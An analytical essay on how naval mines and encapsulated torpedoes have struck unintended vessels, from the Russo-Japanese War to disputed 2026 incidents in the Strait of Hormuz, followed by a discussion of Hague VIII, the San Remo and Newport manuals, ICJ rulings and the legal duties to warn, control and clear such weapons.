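Mines have sunk neutral fishing boats, a hospital ship and part of a convoy belonging to the side that laid them. Some of the deaths happened years after the war had ended. No published account describes an encapsulated torpedo attacking any vessel, so all the evidence of what a waiting weapon can do to the wrong ship comes from ordinary mines.

Nobody seems to have published a full count of ships that mines hit by mistake. Hartmann reports that all sides laid about 240,000 mines in the First World War, and that these sank or critically damaged more than 600 ships. About 200 of these ships were warships, not counting German submarines, so roughly 400 were merchant ships and other vessels. The total does not separate neutral ships from enemy merchant ships, which a navy might have wanted to sink. Some navies also mined busy channels knowing that neutral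 ships used them, so hitting those ships was arguably not a mistake.

### From Port Arthur to the Kattegat

Russia and Japan both moored contact mines off the coast of neutral China during their war of 1904 and 1905. China's delegate told the Hague peace conference of 1907 that the mines had since killed five or six hundred Chinese civilians in coastal steamers, fishing boats and junks. This was the Chinese government's estimate, and no independent count seems to exist. Many of the mines had broken loose and drifted, still live, into unmined waters. The conference adopted Hague VIII partly in response.

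These mines could not distinguish a junk from a battleship. Their cables also broke, they stayed armed after breaking loose, and they had no timer to shut them off after the war. Correcting any one of these faults would have saved many of the victims.

The British hospital ship Britannic, a sister of the Titanic, hit a mine in the Aegean Sea on 21 November 1916 and sank, killing 30 people. The German submarine U-73 had laid the minefield some weeks earlier. Better sensors would not have prevented the sinking. Britannic was one of the largest ships afloat, so a mine designed to target only large vessels would have been especially likely to fire. To avoid attacking it, a mine would have had to recognise this particular ship and hold a record of its protected status.

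Navies have also lost ships to their own side's minefields. On 5 July 1942 the Allied convoy QP 13, returning from the Soviet Union, ran into a British minefield off Iceland after its leading escort, HMS Niger, misjudged its position in bad weather. Niger and at least four merchant ships sank. Hartmann writes that Britain and the United States laid 300,000 mines in the Second World War and that more than two-thirds of them were defensive and "sank virtually no ships", presumably meaning enemy ships.

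Mines also killed people after the fighting was over, when any ship they hit would be hit by mistake. The Danish passenger steamer Kjøbenhavn struck a leftover mine in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden, in June 1948, and 48 people died.

### The Corfu Channel, 1946

On 22 October 1946 the British destroyers Saumarez and Volage hit mines in the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. More than forty sailors died. The Royal Navy had swept the channel in 1944 and 1945 and considered it safe. British forces went back on 12 and 13 November and found 22 moored contact mines, according to *Naval mines* (Letts, 2017).

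The condition of the mines suggested that someone had laid them recently, although the accident looked like another case of leftover mines. *An Act of War?* (Truver, 2014) attributes the mines to Albania. The International Court of Justice did not establish who had laid them, but it held Albania responsible because it must have known about them and had warned nobody.

A modern target detection device would probably not have saved the two destroyers, because a mine set to attack only warships would have classified them correctly and fired. Its sensors could not have detected that Britain and Albania were at peace. A warning to shipping would have saved both ships, whatever kind of mine was in the channel.

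### Nicaragua and the Red Sea, 1984

In early 1984, while the United States was supporting rebels against Nicaragua's government, people working for the Central Intelligence Agency laid mines in or near the ports of Corinto, Puerto Sandino and El Bluff. Nicaragua reported two deaths and damage to about a dozen vessels, including Dutch, Panamanian, Soviet and Japanese ships. The International Court of Justice, which ruled on these events in 1986, had no direct evidence of the type of mine. Press reports described small devices on the seabed that made a loud explosion but were unlikely to sink a ship.

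The United States did not officially warn shipping. The mines' users apparently wanted to frighten merchant ships away from the ports, so the mines hit roughly the intended kind of vessel. More selective sensors would not have helped the crews, because people had already decided to endanger them.

That summer, ships began reporting underwater explosions in the Red Sea and the Gulf of Suez. Truver counts as many as 23 reports of damage, four of which were probably insurance fraud, and attributes the rest to Libya. The weapons were bottom mines, a Soviet or East German export type previously unknown in the West. It took about a year to establish beyond reasonable doubt that Libya had laid them.

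This case is harder to reconcile with the view that better sensors protect neutral ships. A ship's hull cannot touch a mine on the seabed, so these were presumably influence mines, and they were a recent design. They still damaged up to 19 merchant ships on one of the world's main trade routes. Libya may have wanted to hit merchant ships or may have chosen settings that responded to almost anything, but in either case the technology did not make the minefield selective.

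### The Gulf, 1987 and 1988

Iran and Iraq both laid mines during their war of 1980 to 1988. On 24 July 1987 the Bridgeton, a Kuwaiti supertanker that had switched to the American flag to get naval protection, hit a mine near Kuwait while American warships were escorting it. The warships then followed in its wake, because a supertanker could survive another explosion better than they could. According to a Los Angeles Times headline that Letts cites, the Bridgeton was the fifth Gulf tanker to hit a mine.

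On 10 August the Texaco Caribbean, a tanker on charter to American interests, hit a mine near Fujairah, just outside the Gulf. It was carrying Iranian oil. If Iran laid the mine, which is likely but unproven, it damaged a ship carrying its own exports, because a mine's sensors cannot detect who sold a tanker its cargo.

The frigate USS Samuel B. Roberts hit a contact mine in April 1988 and nearly broke in two, but nobody died. Truver identifies the weapon as an Iranian SADAF-02 that cost about $1,500 and did some $96 million of damage. The International Court of Justice later found the evidence that Iran laid the mine suggestive but not conclusive, since Iran and Iraq were both laying mines. The United States was not formally a party to their war, but it was protecting Kuwaiti tankers from Iran, which may well have been glad to hit an American warship. Nobody has established what Iran intended,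 so the frigate may not have been an unintended victim.

Clearing a minefield takes longer when someone else laid it. Iraq laid about 1,300 mines in the northern Gulf in 1990 and 1991, and a multinational force needed more than two years to make the area safe. The Americans needed about five months, including interruptions, to clear their own mines at Haiphong, most of which had expired.

### Mines adrift off Libya and in the Black Sea

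The people who lay a moored mine choose its location and may warn ships away from it, but a mine that breaks its cable drifts elsewhere. Hague VIII therefore requires a moored contact mine to become harmless as soon as it breaks loose.

In April 2011, forces loyal to the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi used inflatable boats to lay at least three mines about a mile off the port of Misrata. NATO, their enemy, happened to be watching and warned the port. The port closed temporarily and cancelled two humanitarian ship movements. By the time the British minehunter Brocklesby arrived, one of the mines had already drifted free.

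Drifting mines have been a problem in the Black Sea since Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. NATO navies and their partners had reportedly found more than 100 by 2024, according to Pedrozo's *Use of Naval Mines During an International Armed Conflict*. Official navigation warnings alerted ships to mines in the western part of the sea. A mine damaged a Romanian minesweeper in September 2022. In December 2023, Ukraine's military reported that a bulk carrier bound for a Danube port had hit a mine, injuring two of its crew.

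Pedrozo, a former US Navy lawyer, describes the weapons as apparently moored contact mines that stayed live after breaking loose, and concludes that Russia broke the rules on such mines. The description fits the evidence, but the conclusion is less certain. Pedrozo writes only that Russia "purportedly" mined the approaches to Ukrainian ports, and Russia has blamed minefields that Ukraine laid to defend its coast. Both countries inherited Soviet mines, so the type of mine alone is not enough to tell who laid it.

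An old, simple mechanism that disarms a mine when its cable breaks would have prevented most of the danger from drifting mines. Better target recognition might have protected some passing ships, but it would have left live mines drifting along shipping lanes with their sensors and circuits in an unknown state.

### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran moved to close the Strait of Hormuz. The strait had carried nearly a fifth of the world's crude oil, according to MarineLink's *Tanker On Fire After Struck By Projectile Near Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

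There is strong evidence that Iran laid mines in the Strait of Hormuz. *The US Navy Says the Hormuz Mine Routes Are Now Clear* (Kazianis, 2026) reports that Iran itself warns ships about mines on routes it has not approved, and that the United States spent four and a half months clearing them. There may not have been many mines. American officials counted 11 among more than 200 suspicious objects, according to an Axios report relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *Only 11 Out of 200 Mine-Like Objects Found in Hormuz Were Actual* (2026). Searchers therefore had to examine about 17 harmless objects for every mine.

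In July, the US Navy's top officer said that Iran was using mines to push merchant ships into lanes near its own shore, where it could control traffic and collect tolls (Schuler, 2026, *Iran Mining Hormuz to Funnel Ships Into Its Waters, U.S. Navy Says*). A few mines may have been enough, and they could divert ships without hitting any, as long as shipowners believed the mines were there.

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced in August that the international shipping lanes were clear, but the wider strait may still contain mines. Izvestia Ukraine's *США не вдалося знайти та знешкодити всі встановлені Іраном міни*, citing Bloomberg, reported that currents had shifted the mines and that the Americans had not dealt with all of them. Schuler's (2026) *U.S. Rejects Iran's Mine Claim as Hormuz Shipping Threat Remains Severe* reported that in September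 the Joint Maritime Information Center, which advises merchant ships on threats, was still warning of drifting or uncharted mines. Iran has claimed that only it knows where the mines are, but it may not know either if currents have moved them.

The United States also accuses Iran of trying to lay more mines. On 30 August American forces struck two launchers on Larak Island. A US official said Iranian forces had been preparing to fire rockets carrying sea mines into the Strait of Hormuz (Ravid, 2026, *U.S. strikes Iran to prevent Hormuz mine threat*). On 29 November an American aircraft destroyed an uncrewed boat before it could lay any mines, according to Central Command, which released footage of the strike.

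It is unclear whether a mine has hit any ship. Iran has claimed such strikes since at least 26 July, when *After two quiet days, oil tanker hits mine in Strait of Hormuz* (Ben Ari, 2026) reported Iran's account of a tanker that had "strayed" from the Iranian route. In October Iran announced that two more tankers, each carrying about two million barrels of oil, had hit mines on an unauthorised route. The headline of MarineLink's *Two Oil Tankers Hit Mines While Crossing Strait of Hormuz* (2026) states the claim as fact, but MarineLink found no independent confirmation.

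Other accounts of the same or similar incidents usually describe a different weapon:

- In September Iran announced that the tanker El Gaia had hit a mine. Central Command replied that an Iranian missile had disabled the ship in August and that a drone had hit it again while it lay off Oman.
- In late October Iran blamed its mines for explosions on another tanker. According to Open Magazine's *Tanker Hit by Two Explosive Devices in Strait of Hormuz, Crew Safe*, shipping authorities attributed the blasts to devices fixed to the hull. A small boat had reportedly attached them, so they were not naval mines in the usual sense.
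- On 20 November United Kingdom Maritime Trade Operations (UKMTO), a naval agency that relays reports from merchant ships, reported that a projectile had hit a tanker near Khasab in Oman. Iran's Revolutionary Guards then announced that a tanker had hit a mine near Khasab.
- The next day UKMTO reported projectile strikes on a tanker's stern and on a tanker's engine room, possibly the same ship, while Iran's navy reported a mine strike. Reuters could not verify the Iranian account or match it to either report, according to gCaptain's *Two Tanker Incidents Reported Near Oman; Vessel Hit Mine East Of Hormuz* (2026).

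One official notice is more consistent with a mine. UKMTO (2026) reported that the master of an outbound tanker described an explosion at the port waterline on the night of 5 November. The crew were safe and the ship continued under its own power. UKMTO called the incident an attack but gave no cause, and an explosive boat or a device on the hull could have had the same effect.

*U.S. Strike Reveals Iran Is Still Trying to Mine Strait of Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026) reports that Iran's claims had "largely gone unsubstantiated" by 30 November. The Guards then announced that five tankers had hit mines on 1 December alone, and Iran's navy reported another mine strike early the next day. *Iran Says Tanker Catches Fire After Hitting Sea Mine* (gCaptain, 2026) says that maritime agencies tend to report fewer incidents than the Guards do and often attribute them to projectiles.

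Five strikes in a day would be a lot for leftover mines in a strait where protected traffic averaged about 20 ships a day in September. A newly laid minefield could cause that many, but so could deliberate attacks. Both governments also have reasons to prefer their own version. Iran can blame a ship that hits a mine for leaving the approved route, while the United States would lose credibility if the lanes were not clear. The most likely explanation is that Iran laid mines but hit most of these tankers with other weapons. As of early December, no public evidence confirms that a mine struck any of them, though mines have not been ruled out in every case.

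### What failed in each case

The table leaves out the claimed strikes at Hormuz, since their cause is in dispute.

| Case | Mine and who laid it | Victims and losses | Main failure | Would recognising ship types have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese coast, from 1904 | Contact; Russia and Japan | 500 to 600 Chinese civilians, by China's estimate | Mooring, shut-off and clearance | Yes, in most cases |
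| Britannic, 1916 | Moored; Germany | Hospital ship sunk, 30 dead | Choice of place, no check on protected status | No |
| Convoy QP 13, 1942 | Moored; Britain | HMS Niger and at least four Allied merchant ships sunk | Navigation | Perhaps for the merchant ships |
| Corfu Channel, 1946 | Contact; unknown | Two British destroyers, more than 40 dead | Warning | No |
| Kjøbenhavn, 1948 | Leftover wartime mine | Danish passenger ship sunk, 48 dead | Shut-off and clearance | Only if set for warships |
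| Nicaragua, 1984 | Probably seabed mines; CIA-backed teams | About a dozen vessels damaged and two dead, according to Nicaragua | Choice of target, warning | No |
| Red Sea, 1984 | Bottom influence; Libya | Up to 19 ships damaged | Choice of target or settings, warning | Only if Libya wanted to spare merchant ships |
| Gulf tankers, 1987 | Moored; probably Iran | Bridgeton, Texaco Caribbean and others damaged | Choice of target, warning | Probably not |
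| Samuel B. Roberts, 1988 | Contact; probably Iran | US frigate badly damaged | Warning, if the strike was unintended | No |
| Black Sea, since 2022 | Contact; Russia or Ukraine | Several ships damaged, some crew injured | Mooring and shut-off | Perhaps |

Better target recognition would clearly have helped only off the Chinese coast, because most of the victims there were in small civilian boats that looked nothing like the intended targets. In several other cases, it would have helped only if the minelayer had wanted to spare merchant ships. A selective mine follows its user's choice of target more precisely, but some of these users chose badly or did not care which ships they hit.

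Suppose *n* vessels that a mine should spare come within its range while it is live, and it fires on a share *f* of them. In a large minefield, the expected number of wrongful attacks is roughly *n* × *f*. Better sensors reduce *f*, while warnings, accurate charts, sound moorings and time limits reduce *n*. A mine that is ten times more selective but stays live ten times longer in the same traffic therefore does about as much accidental harm as the one it replaced.

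### The claim that modern mines are highly discriminating

Modern mines may still deserve their reputation for being selective. None of the confirmed cases is known to involve a digital target detection device with a library of signatures, so these cases do not show that the reputation is wrong. The record is also biased towards failures, because nobody records a neutral ship passing safely over a selective mine. But navies have not published results from real traffic that support this reputation, and the examples from 1984 show that a newer influence mine can be as dangerous to merchant ships as an old contact mine.

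The claim also covers only some of the mines that navies own. In 2014 Truver estimated that countries other than the United States held perhaps a million mines of more than 300 types, and wrote that many navies still had contact mines. A contact mine costs $1,500 and can cripple a frigate, so it appeals to countries that cannot afford more sophisticated mines. Ships in the next war are therefore likely to meet both contact mines and more sophisticated ones.

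A better argument for encapsulated torpedoes is that a weapon that reliably attacked only submerged submarines would have spared every vessel in the table, since all of them were on the surface. The remaining risk of mistaken attacks would be mainly to neutral and friendly submarines.

An attack on the wrong submarine would be hard to trace. At Corfu, the British had survivors, two damaged ships and 22 mines to examine within three weeks. By contrast, searchers took a year to find the wreck of the Argentine submarine San Juan, which sank in 2017, though no weapon is known to have been involved. If an encapsulated torpedo sank the wrong submarine, the navy that laid it might not find out, and would have strong reasons to keep quiet if it did.

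## What the law of naval mines requires

Only one treaty deals specifically with naval mines, and its drafters had contact mines in mind. Delegates agreed on it at The Hague in 1907, two years after the Russo-Japanese War. According to Chatham House, the leading naval powers wanted a ban, especially on mines without anchors, while rising naval powers wanted to keep a weapon that could slow a pursuer or help blockade a port. Britain proposed confining contact mines to the territorial waters of the countries at war, or to within ten nautical miles of a naval port. The final text included no such limit, so it left the high seas open to mining.

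### Hague VIII article by article

The *Convention (VIII) relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907), or Hague VIII, sets out its main rules in five short articles. Article 1 is about design. An unanchored contact mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it ceases to control it. Chatham House explains that the hour gave a fleeing warship time to escape behind its own mines, while limiting the danger to ships that came later. An anchored contact mine may stay live longer, but it must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose. A torpedo must become harmless once it has missed.

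Only the torpedo clause's wording plainly covers an encapsulated torpedo. The clause does not mention contact, and it applies whether the torpedo came from a ship's tube or from a capsule moored to the seabed.

Article 2 forbids laying contact mines off an enemy's coast and ports "with the sole object of intercepting commercial shipping". The word "sole" makes the ban easy to avoid, because a navy can nearly always name a second purpose. Pedrozo reads the article as allowing mines in a blockade even if the mines incidentally harm merchant ships. France and Germany accepted the treaty without Article 2. The article hardly affects a weapon meant to attack only submarines.

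Article 3 matters most for weapons that wait. Users of anchored contact mines must take "every possible precaution" for peaceful shipping and do their utmost to make the mines harmless within a limited time, which the treaty does not specify. If the mines are no longer under surveillance, the users must announce the danger zones to shipowners and governments "as soon as military exigencies permit". The drafters therefore expected that a navy might stop watching its minefield, and they required a public warning instead.

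Under Article 4, neutral countries that mine their own coasts must follow the same rules and warn shipowners in advance. Under Article 5, each country must do its utmost after the war to remove the mines it laid. If it laid anchored mines off the enemy's coast, it must tell the enemy where they are, and each side then clears its own waters.

The later articles weaken these rules. Article 6 lets a country with non-compliant mines convert them "as soon as possible", without a deadline. Under Article 7, the treaty applies only if every country in the war is a party, so a single non-party frees the others from its rules. According to Verdragenbank's *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines*, the Dutch register of parties, the treaty took effect on 26 January 1910. The parties promised to reopen the subject six months before the initial seven-year term ended, but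 that date fell in July 1916, when parties including Britain, France and Germany were at war. The planned third peace conference never met, and the treaty has stayed in force unrevised.

Haines (2014) concludes in *1907 Hague Convention VIII* that the treaty has never strictly applied in any war. Its practical importance therefore depends on whether its rules have become customary law, which binds states even if they never signed a treaty.

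### Do rules for contact mines reach influence mines?

Haines, who reads the treaty most narrowly, says it covers contact mines and effectively excludes modern influence mines, but has influenced customary law on mines of all kinds. Lawyers combined that custom with other rules, including the peacetime law of the sea, when they wrote the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994). Haines sees evidence that states are coming to accept the manual's articles on mines as custom in their own right.

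The San Remo Manual is a restatement by experts, not a treaty. Its rules apply to mines in general, not only contact mines. Mines must neutralise themselves if they break loose or if "control over them is otherwise lost". Countries at war must record where they lay mines, lay none in neutral waters and give neutral ships safe alternative routes on the high seas. After the war they must remove their mines or "render harmless" those they leave. Hague VIII mentions only removal at that stage, so sterilising a mine and leaving it on the seabed fits the manual better than the treaty.

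In *Beyond Hague VIII* (2014), Letts, a former Australian naval officer, agrees that on a strict reading the treaty covers only contact mines. The paper draws four broader principles from the treaty and custom: mines must serve a legitimate military purpose, their users must keep some control over them or be able to make them safe if they lose control, users must give notice of minefields, and they must record the locations so that someone can clear the mines later. These principles would apply to an encapsulated torpedo but are much less precise than a one-hour limit.

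Plotnikov (2025) goes further in *International Law on Naval Mines*, concluding that the rules cover both contact and influence mines. Much of the article's evidence weighs against treating the treaty as customary law. Only 28 states have ratified it, Russia, Spain and Portugal never joined, and Article 7 expressly limits it to parties. Plotnikov responds that the treaty reflects older principles that are undoubtedly customary, such as distinguishing military targets from civilian ones. In the abstract, Plotnikov calls the treaty itself "highly likely" to be custom, but the body of the article supports only the weaker claim that the principles behind it are.

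Plotnikov relies on military manuals to assess whether the rules cover influence mines. The British, New Zealand and Norwegian manuals apply their rules to mines of every type, the French manual is ambiguous, and none of the manuals Plotnikov examined excludes influence mines. The lack of an exclusion is weak evidence of what a government believes it must do, but a state that thought its influence mines were exempt would have had a reason to say so in its manual.

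The newest restatement of the law, *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare* (2023; second edition 2025), does not settle the dispute. It aims to state only existing law. It was written by experts who left the revision of the San Remo Manual because they thought the work too slow and too constrained, according to one of them, Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, in the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein*. In the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025), co-author James Kraska reports no major change of doctrine, and none of the revisions he highlights concerns mines. Plotnikov writes that the Newport Manual separates contact from influence mines but repeats the 1907 rules without deciding whether they cover both. Pedrozo, another co-author, calls Hague VIII a "general guide" for the use of all naval mines, which is weaker than calling it binding.

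These writers all think the law limits influence mines, but they disagree about whether the exact 1907 requirements apply or only the principles behind them. The answer affects what a designer must build. The San Remo Manual requires any mine that breaks loose to neutralise itself. Chatham House considers this unnecessary for mines that can discriminate, since their users should already have programmed them to attack only lawful targets.

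The San Remo rule is safer for an encapsulated torpedo. Even if its sensors still work perfectly, a drifting capsule may end up somewhere its planners did not choose. It can enter neutral waters, where its owner may not attack even an enemy submarine, and the vessels that pass it there may be quite different from those the planners expected.

A new treaty could settle the matter, and both Haines and Plotnikov would like one. Sweden proposed adding rules on naval mines to the UN convention on conventional weapons, but few states supported the idea.

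### The court rulings on Corfu and Nicaragua

The International Court of Justice has twice ruled on failures to warn about mines. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, it based Albania's duty to warn on general principles, including the freedom of shipping and "elementary considerations of humanity, even more exacting in peace than in war". It did not base the duty on Hague VIII, which applies in wartime.

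The court also ruled against Britain for sweeping the channel afterwards without Albania's consent. Chatham House doubts that this part of the ruling would carry much weight today. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state may not suspend passage through an international strait, so other states have a stronger argument for clearing mines from one if ships have no safe alternative route.

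In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice held that laying mines in another country's waters without its consent violates that country's sovereignty and is a use of force. The United States committed a separate breach by failing to "make known the existence and location of the mines laid by it". A warning would have avoided that second breach, but the mining would still have been unlawful.

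Letts takes both rulings as support for a customary duty to warn in peace and war. Plotnikov reads them more cautiously, because the court never declared Hague VIII itself to be custom. Both readings fit the judgments, since a duty to warn can be customary even if the rest of the treaty is not.

The Nicaragua ruling is also better evidence about influence mines than any military manual. The court found a breach without direct evidence of what kind of mine the CIA's teams had used, so the duty to warn cannot have depended on whether a ship had to touch a mine to set it off. But neither ruling establishes how long a country at war may delay a warning for military reasons, because by Letts's account neither case fell under the law of war between states.

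### When does a mine attack?

Under the law of war, an attacker must aim only at military objectives (distinction). It must not attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage (proportionality), and it must take feasible steps to reduce that harm (precautions). A 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, sets out these rules but mostly exempts fighting at sea from them. Letts therefore looks to customary law and finds it unclear how much of the rule on precautions is customary.

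All three rules concern attacks, but when a mine waits for months, it is hard to identify when the attack occurs. The San Remo Manual treats laying mines as an attack. According to Heintschel von Heinegg, the Newport Manual classifies mines that close an area as a method of warfare, and mines designed or used to attack a specific target as a means of warfare. Pedrozo writes that mines of the second kind fall under the law of targeting.

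An encapsulated torpedo could fit either description. But a minefield closes an area mainly because people know or suspect it is there. Until the enemy notices its losses, a secret minefield works only by hitting vessels, so the targeting rules should apply to it in full.

If laying the weapon counts as the attack, the commander has to meet the legal tests with the information available then. The San Remo Manual requires "all feasible measures" to find out what else is in the area, and care in choosing the weapon. A commander can do both for an encapsulated torpedo by studying traffic and choosing the site, settings and time limit. If the attack takes place only when the weapon fires, nobody is there to take these precautions.

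On either view, the manual requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack as soon as it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive. A navy that cannot communicate with its weapon may learn that the harm would be excessive and be unable to stop the attack. The navy created that limit when it chose the weapon, and the manual's duty of care covers that choice too. This weakens any defence that the law demands only what is feasible and that recalling the weapon was not. If a weapon that people could switch off would have done the job, the commander needs a reason for not using it, and that reason will be harder to find as remote control improves.

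In Letts's view, whether a mine satisfies the rule of distinction depends mostly on how it is used, not on its type. No treaty or manual gives an acceptable error rate. The share of a mine's attacks made on the wrong vessels depends on the traffic around it, so the same weapon could be lawful outside a naval base and indiscriminate in a busy strait. A mine that was lawful when laid could also become indiscriminate if the enemy's submarines leave and other traffic stays.

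The San Remo Manual also exempts vessels that have surrendered from attack, but a mine cannot detect a surrender. A weapon that attacked only submerged submarines would avoid most such attacks if surrendering submarines stayed on the surface, as the Allies ordered German submarines to do in May 1945. It could still attack a submarine that was submerged and had not yet heard that the war had ended.

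Letts concludes that the proportionality rule has limited relevance to mines, because a state cannot know who will be aboard a ship that arrives long after the mine is laid. This seems too strong, since the rule depends on what the attacker expects, and a planner who knows nothing about individual ships can still estimate how many will pass and how often the weapon will make a mistake.

The estimate of harm and advantage has to cover the whole arming window, and the two may not accumulate at the same rate. Suppose a weapon stays live for six months, the expected harm to civilians is the same each month, and the expected military advantage halves every month as the enemy adapts. Each month then accounts for about 17 per cent of the total harm, but the first provides about 51 per cent of the advantage and the sixth less than 2 per cent. The San Remo Manual compares harm with the advantage from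 "the attack as a whole", so a planner could use the large advantage in the early months to justify keeping the weapon live in the later ones. Requiring a separate justification for each extra month would produce shorter time limits.

Letts also asks whether a state must keep reassessing its need for a minefield after laying it, or whether giving notice is enough, and finds no clear answer. If the state can't communicate with the weapons, it could respond to such a review by issuing a warning or clearing them, but not by quickly shutting them down.

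### American rules by place

In peacetime, the legality of laying a mine depends largely on where it is laid and whether it is armed or controllable. The table gives the American position as Truver summarised it in 2014 from the then-current 2007 edition of the naval commander's handbook. The entry on controllable mines in straits comes from Chatham House instead.

| Waters | Armed mines in peacetime | Controllable mines in peacetime |
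|---|---|---|
| A state's own internal waters | Allowed at any time, no notice needed | Allowed at any time, no notice needed |
| Its own territorial sea and archipelagic waters | Allowed if national security requires it, with notice of the location and removal once the threat ends | Allowed if national security requires it, with no duty to give notice or remove them |
| International straits and archipelagic sea lanes | Not allowed | Unsettled |
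| International waters | Only under the most demanding requirements of self-defence, with prior notice, a presence on the scene and prompt removal | Allowed if they do not unreasonably interfere with other uses of the sea, no notice needed |
| Another state's internal, territorial or archipelagic waters | Only with that state's consent | Only with that state's consent |

Territorial waters extend up to 12 nautical miles from a country's coast. Foreign ships have a right of innocent passage through them, which the coastal state can suspend only temporarily and in specified areas, so armed mines there must be removed once the threat is over. Archipelagic waters are enclosed by the islands of a state such as Indonesia, and archipelagic sea lanes are the routes foreign ships may use to cross them.

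The rules on mines in international waters partly reflect an American view. Chatham House reports disagreement over whether self-defence ever permits armed mines there before a war. Some states also reject controllable mines in those waters, while the United States argues that a mine that cannot fire is not a hazard to navigation.

The law requires a presence on the scene so that somebody can warn approaching ships. A patrol vessel can see a tanker and call it by radio, but it may not detect a submerged submarine, and the submarine may not answer. The patrol would also show roughly where the weapons were. A state could therefore meet the peacetime conditions for an armed encapsulated torpedo in international waters only by giving up most of the weapon's secrecy, and even then the warning might not reach the vessels most at risk.

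In wartime, the American rules relax some of these restrictions and allow armed mines in international waters, but not over an area of indefinite extent. Neutral ships must have a reasonably safe route around or through the minefield. A belligerent may use mines to channel neutral shipping in a strait but not to deny it passage. It still may not mine neutral territorial waters, but it may mine a neutral state's exclusive economic zone. Chatham House adds that the minelayer must notify that state and respect its rights to the resources there.

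These rules create a timing problem for a barrier like the one planned with CAPTOR. Most of the GIUK gap is international water, so the United States could have mined it lawfully once war began, but some submarines would already have passed through by then. To have the barrier ready on the first day of war, the United States would have had to lay the mines in peacetime, either as armed mines with the required warnings and patrols or as controllable mines.

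### Can a weapon that nobody can reach be controllable?

The American definition of a controllable mine requires some form of arming order. An encapsulated torpedo without a receiver cannot receive one, so if it can arm at all, it does not meet the definition and is an armed mine from the day it is laid.

The order has to come from outside the weapon for the distinction to mean anything. A navy could set a timer to make the weapon go live after 90 days and argue that the clock's signal is the order. But other states would then face a weapon that becomes dangerous on a fixed date without any further decision, which is the situation the rules on armed mines are meant to govern.

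The words "some form of" allow the arming order to come from something other than a person. If an automatic controller of the kind the National Research Council envisaged sent the order when seabed sensors detected a submarine, the mines would meet the literal definition even though no person had decided to arm them. The United States could close this gap by changing the definition to require that a person make that decision.

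A mine that arms itself when it stops receiving signals from its owner should not qualify either. No one orders it to arm, and a broken receiver or a noisy stretch of sea could arm it in peacetime.

A dormant weapon with a working receiver counts as controllable only until the arming order arrives. The San Remo Manual requires notification of "the arming of pre-laid mines" as well as the laying of armed ones. A navy that laid its weapons without notice because they were controllable would therefore normally have to give warning as soon as it armed them.

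Other governments cannot easily verify any of this, so the exemption depends on trusting the minelayer. They receive no notice of controllable mines in international waters, so they don't know where to look, and if they found a dormant capsule, it would look like a live one. The Navy has not published enough about Hammerhead for outsiders to tell which rules would apply to it.

### Secrecy and the duty to warn

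An encapsulated torpedo works best if the enemy does not know where it is, but the law of mines generally requires the user to announce the danger. The user can lawfully stay silent in two ways.

Hague VIII and the American handbook both require notice of mines only as soon as military needs permit, and Chatham House concludes that a failure to warn at once is not automatically a violation. A generous reading could excuse silence for as long as surprise is useful, which for a hidden barrier might mean the whole war, but this would leave almost nothing of the duty. A more defensible reading is that a navy may wait while it lays the field or until the first attack, but not for months simply because warnings reduce the number of victims.

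The San Remo Manual does not require notice if the mines "can only detonate against vessels which are military objectives". Taken literally, this test excludes a weapon with any chance of hitting a neutral submarine, and no public evidence shows that any mine passes it. If the designers' intent is enough, CAPTOR would pass on the basis of its description. The manual does not specify a level of reliability between these extremes. For an encapsulated torpedo, both the capsule's sensors and the torpedo's seeker have to pass, because the torpedo is what detonates.

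The exemption also makes more sense for merchant ships than for submarines. A weapon that reliably ignored everything on the surface would pose little danger to ordinary shipping, so warning merchant captains about it would achieve little. It would still endanger neutral submarines, which are warships but not lawful targets. A neutral government might not reveal where its submarines are, so only a warning that reaches that government in advance can protect them.

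The warning does not have to reveal the position of every capsule. According to Plotnikov, the Newport Manual allows notice through diplomatic channels, the International Maritime Organization, notices to mariners or public announcements. A navy could announce that submerged travel is dangerous within a broad area and leave surface ships free to cross it. The navy would lose the advantage of surprise, but enemy submarines might then avoid the area, which is one purpose of a barrier.

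Announcing a minefield might sacrifice less surprise than planners fear, because the enemy cannot be sure that one exists. Letts considers whether falsely declaring a minefield would be perfidy, the forbidden abuse of an enemy's trust in legal protection, and concludes that it could be a legitimate ruse. A navy that declared ten areas and mined two would reveal little about where its mines were. But neutrals would lose the use of eight areas only for the sake of deception, which would be hard to reconcile with the respect the minelayer owes to their use of the high seas.

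The war in the Black Sea shows how weak the duty to give notice of mines can be. Plotnikov finds that neither Russia nor Ukraine has officially confirmed laying mines or told other governments where its own danger zones are. Ukraine closed its ports and issued general warnings, and Colonel Leonid Zaliubovsky, a Ukrainian naval lawyer, says Ukraine notified Russia of mines in Ukrainian waters. Plotnikov concludes that Ukraine would be in breach of Hague VIII if it were a party, but that the customary duty is so loose that a breach is hard to establish.

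### Watching a minefield without contact

Pedrozo cites the Newport Manual and the Pentagon's law of war manual for the view that appropriate precautions "can also include" monitoring a minefield. The navy can then warn approaching neutral ships to keep clear. On this view, monitoring is one of several possible precautions rather than a duty for every minefield. Germany's military manual is stricter and allows minelaying only with effective surveillance, risk control and warning.

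A navy can monitor an ordinary minefield without being able to communicate with the mines. Patrol aircraft, satellites and ships' own radio broadcasts can all show a freighter approaching. The navy can then only turn the ship away, because it cannot switch off the mines.

The method mostly fails for a weapon aimed at submarines, because the vessels at risk are the ones surveillance is least likely to find. If sensors did find one, the navy would have to identify whose it was and get a message to a crew that was trying to stay hidden, possibly within minutes. A navy that could do all this reliably would have less need for an unattended weapon there.

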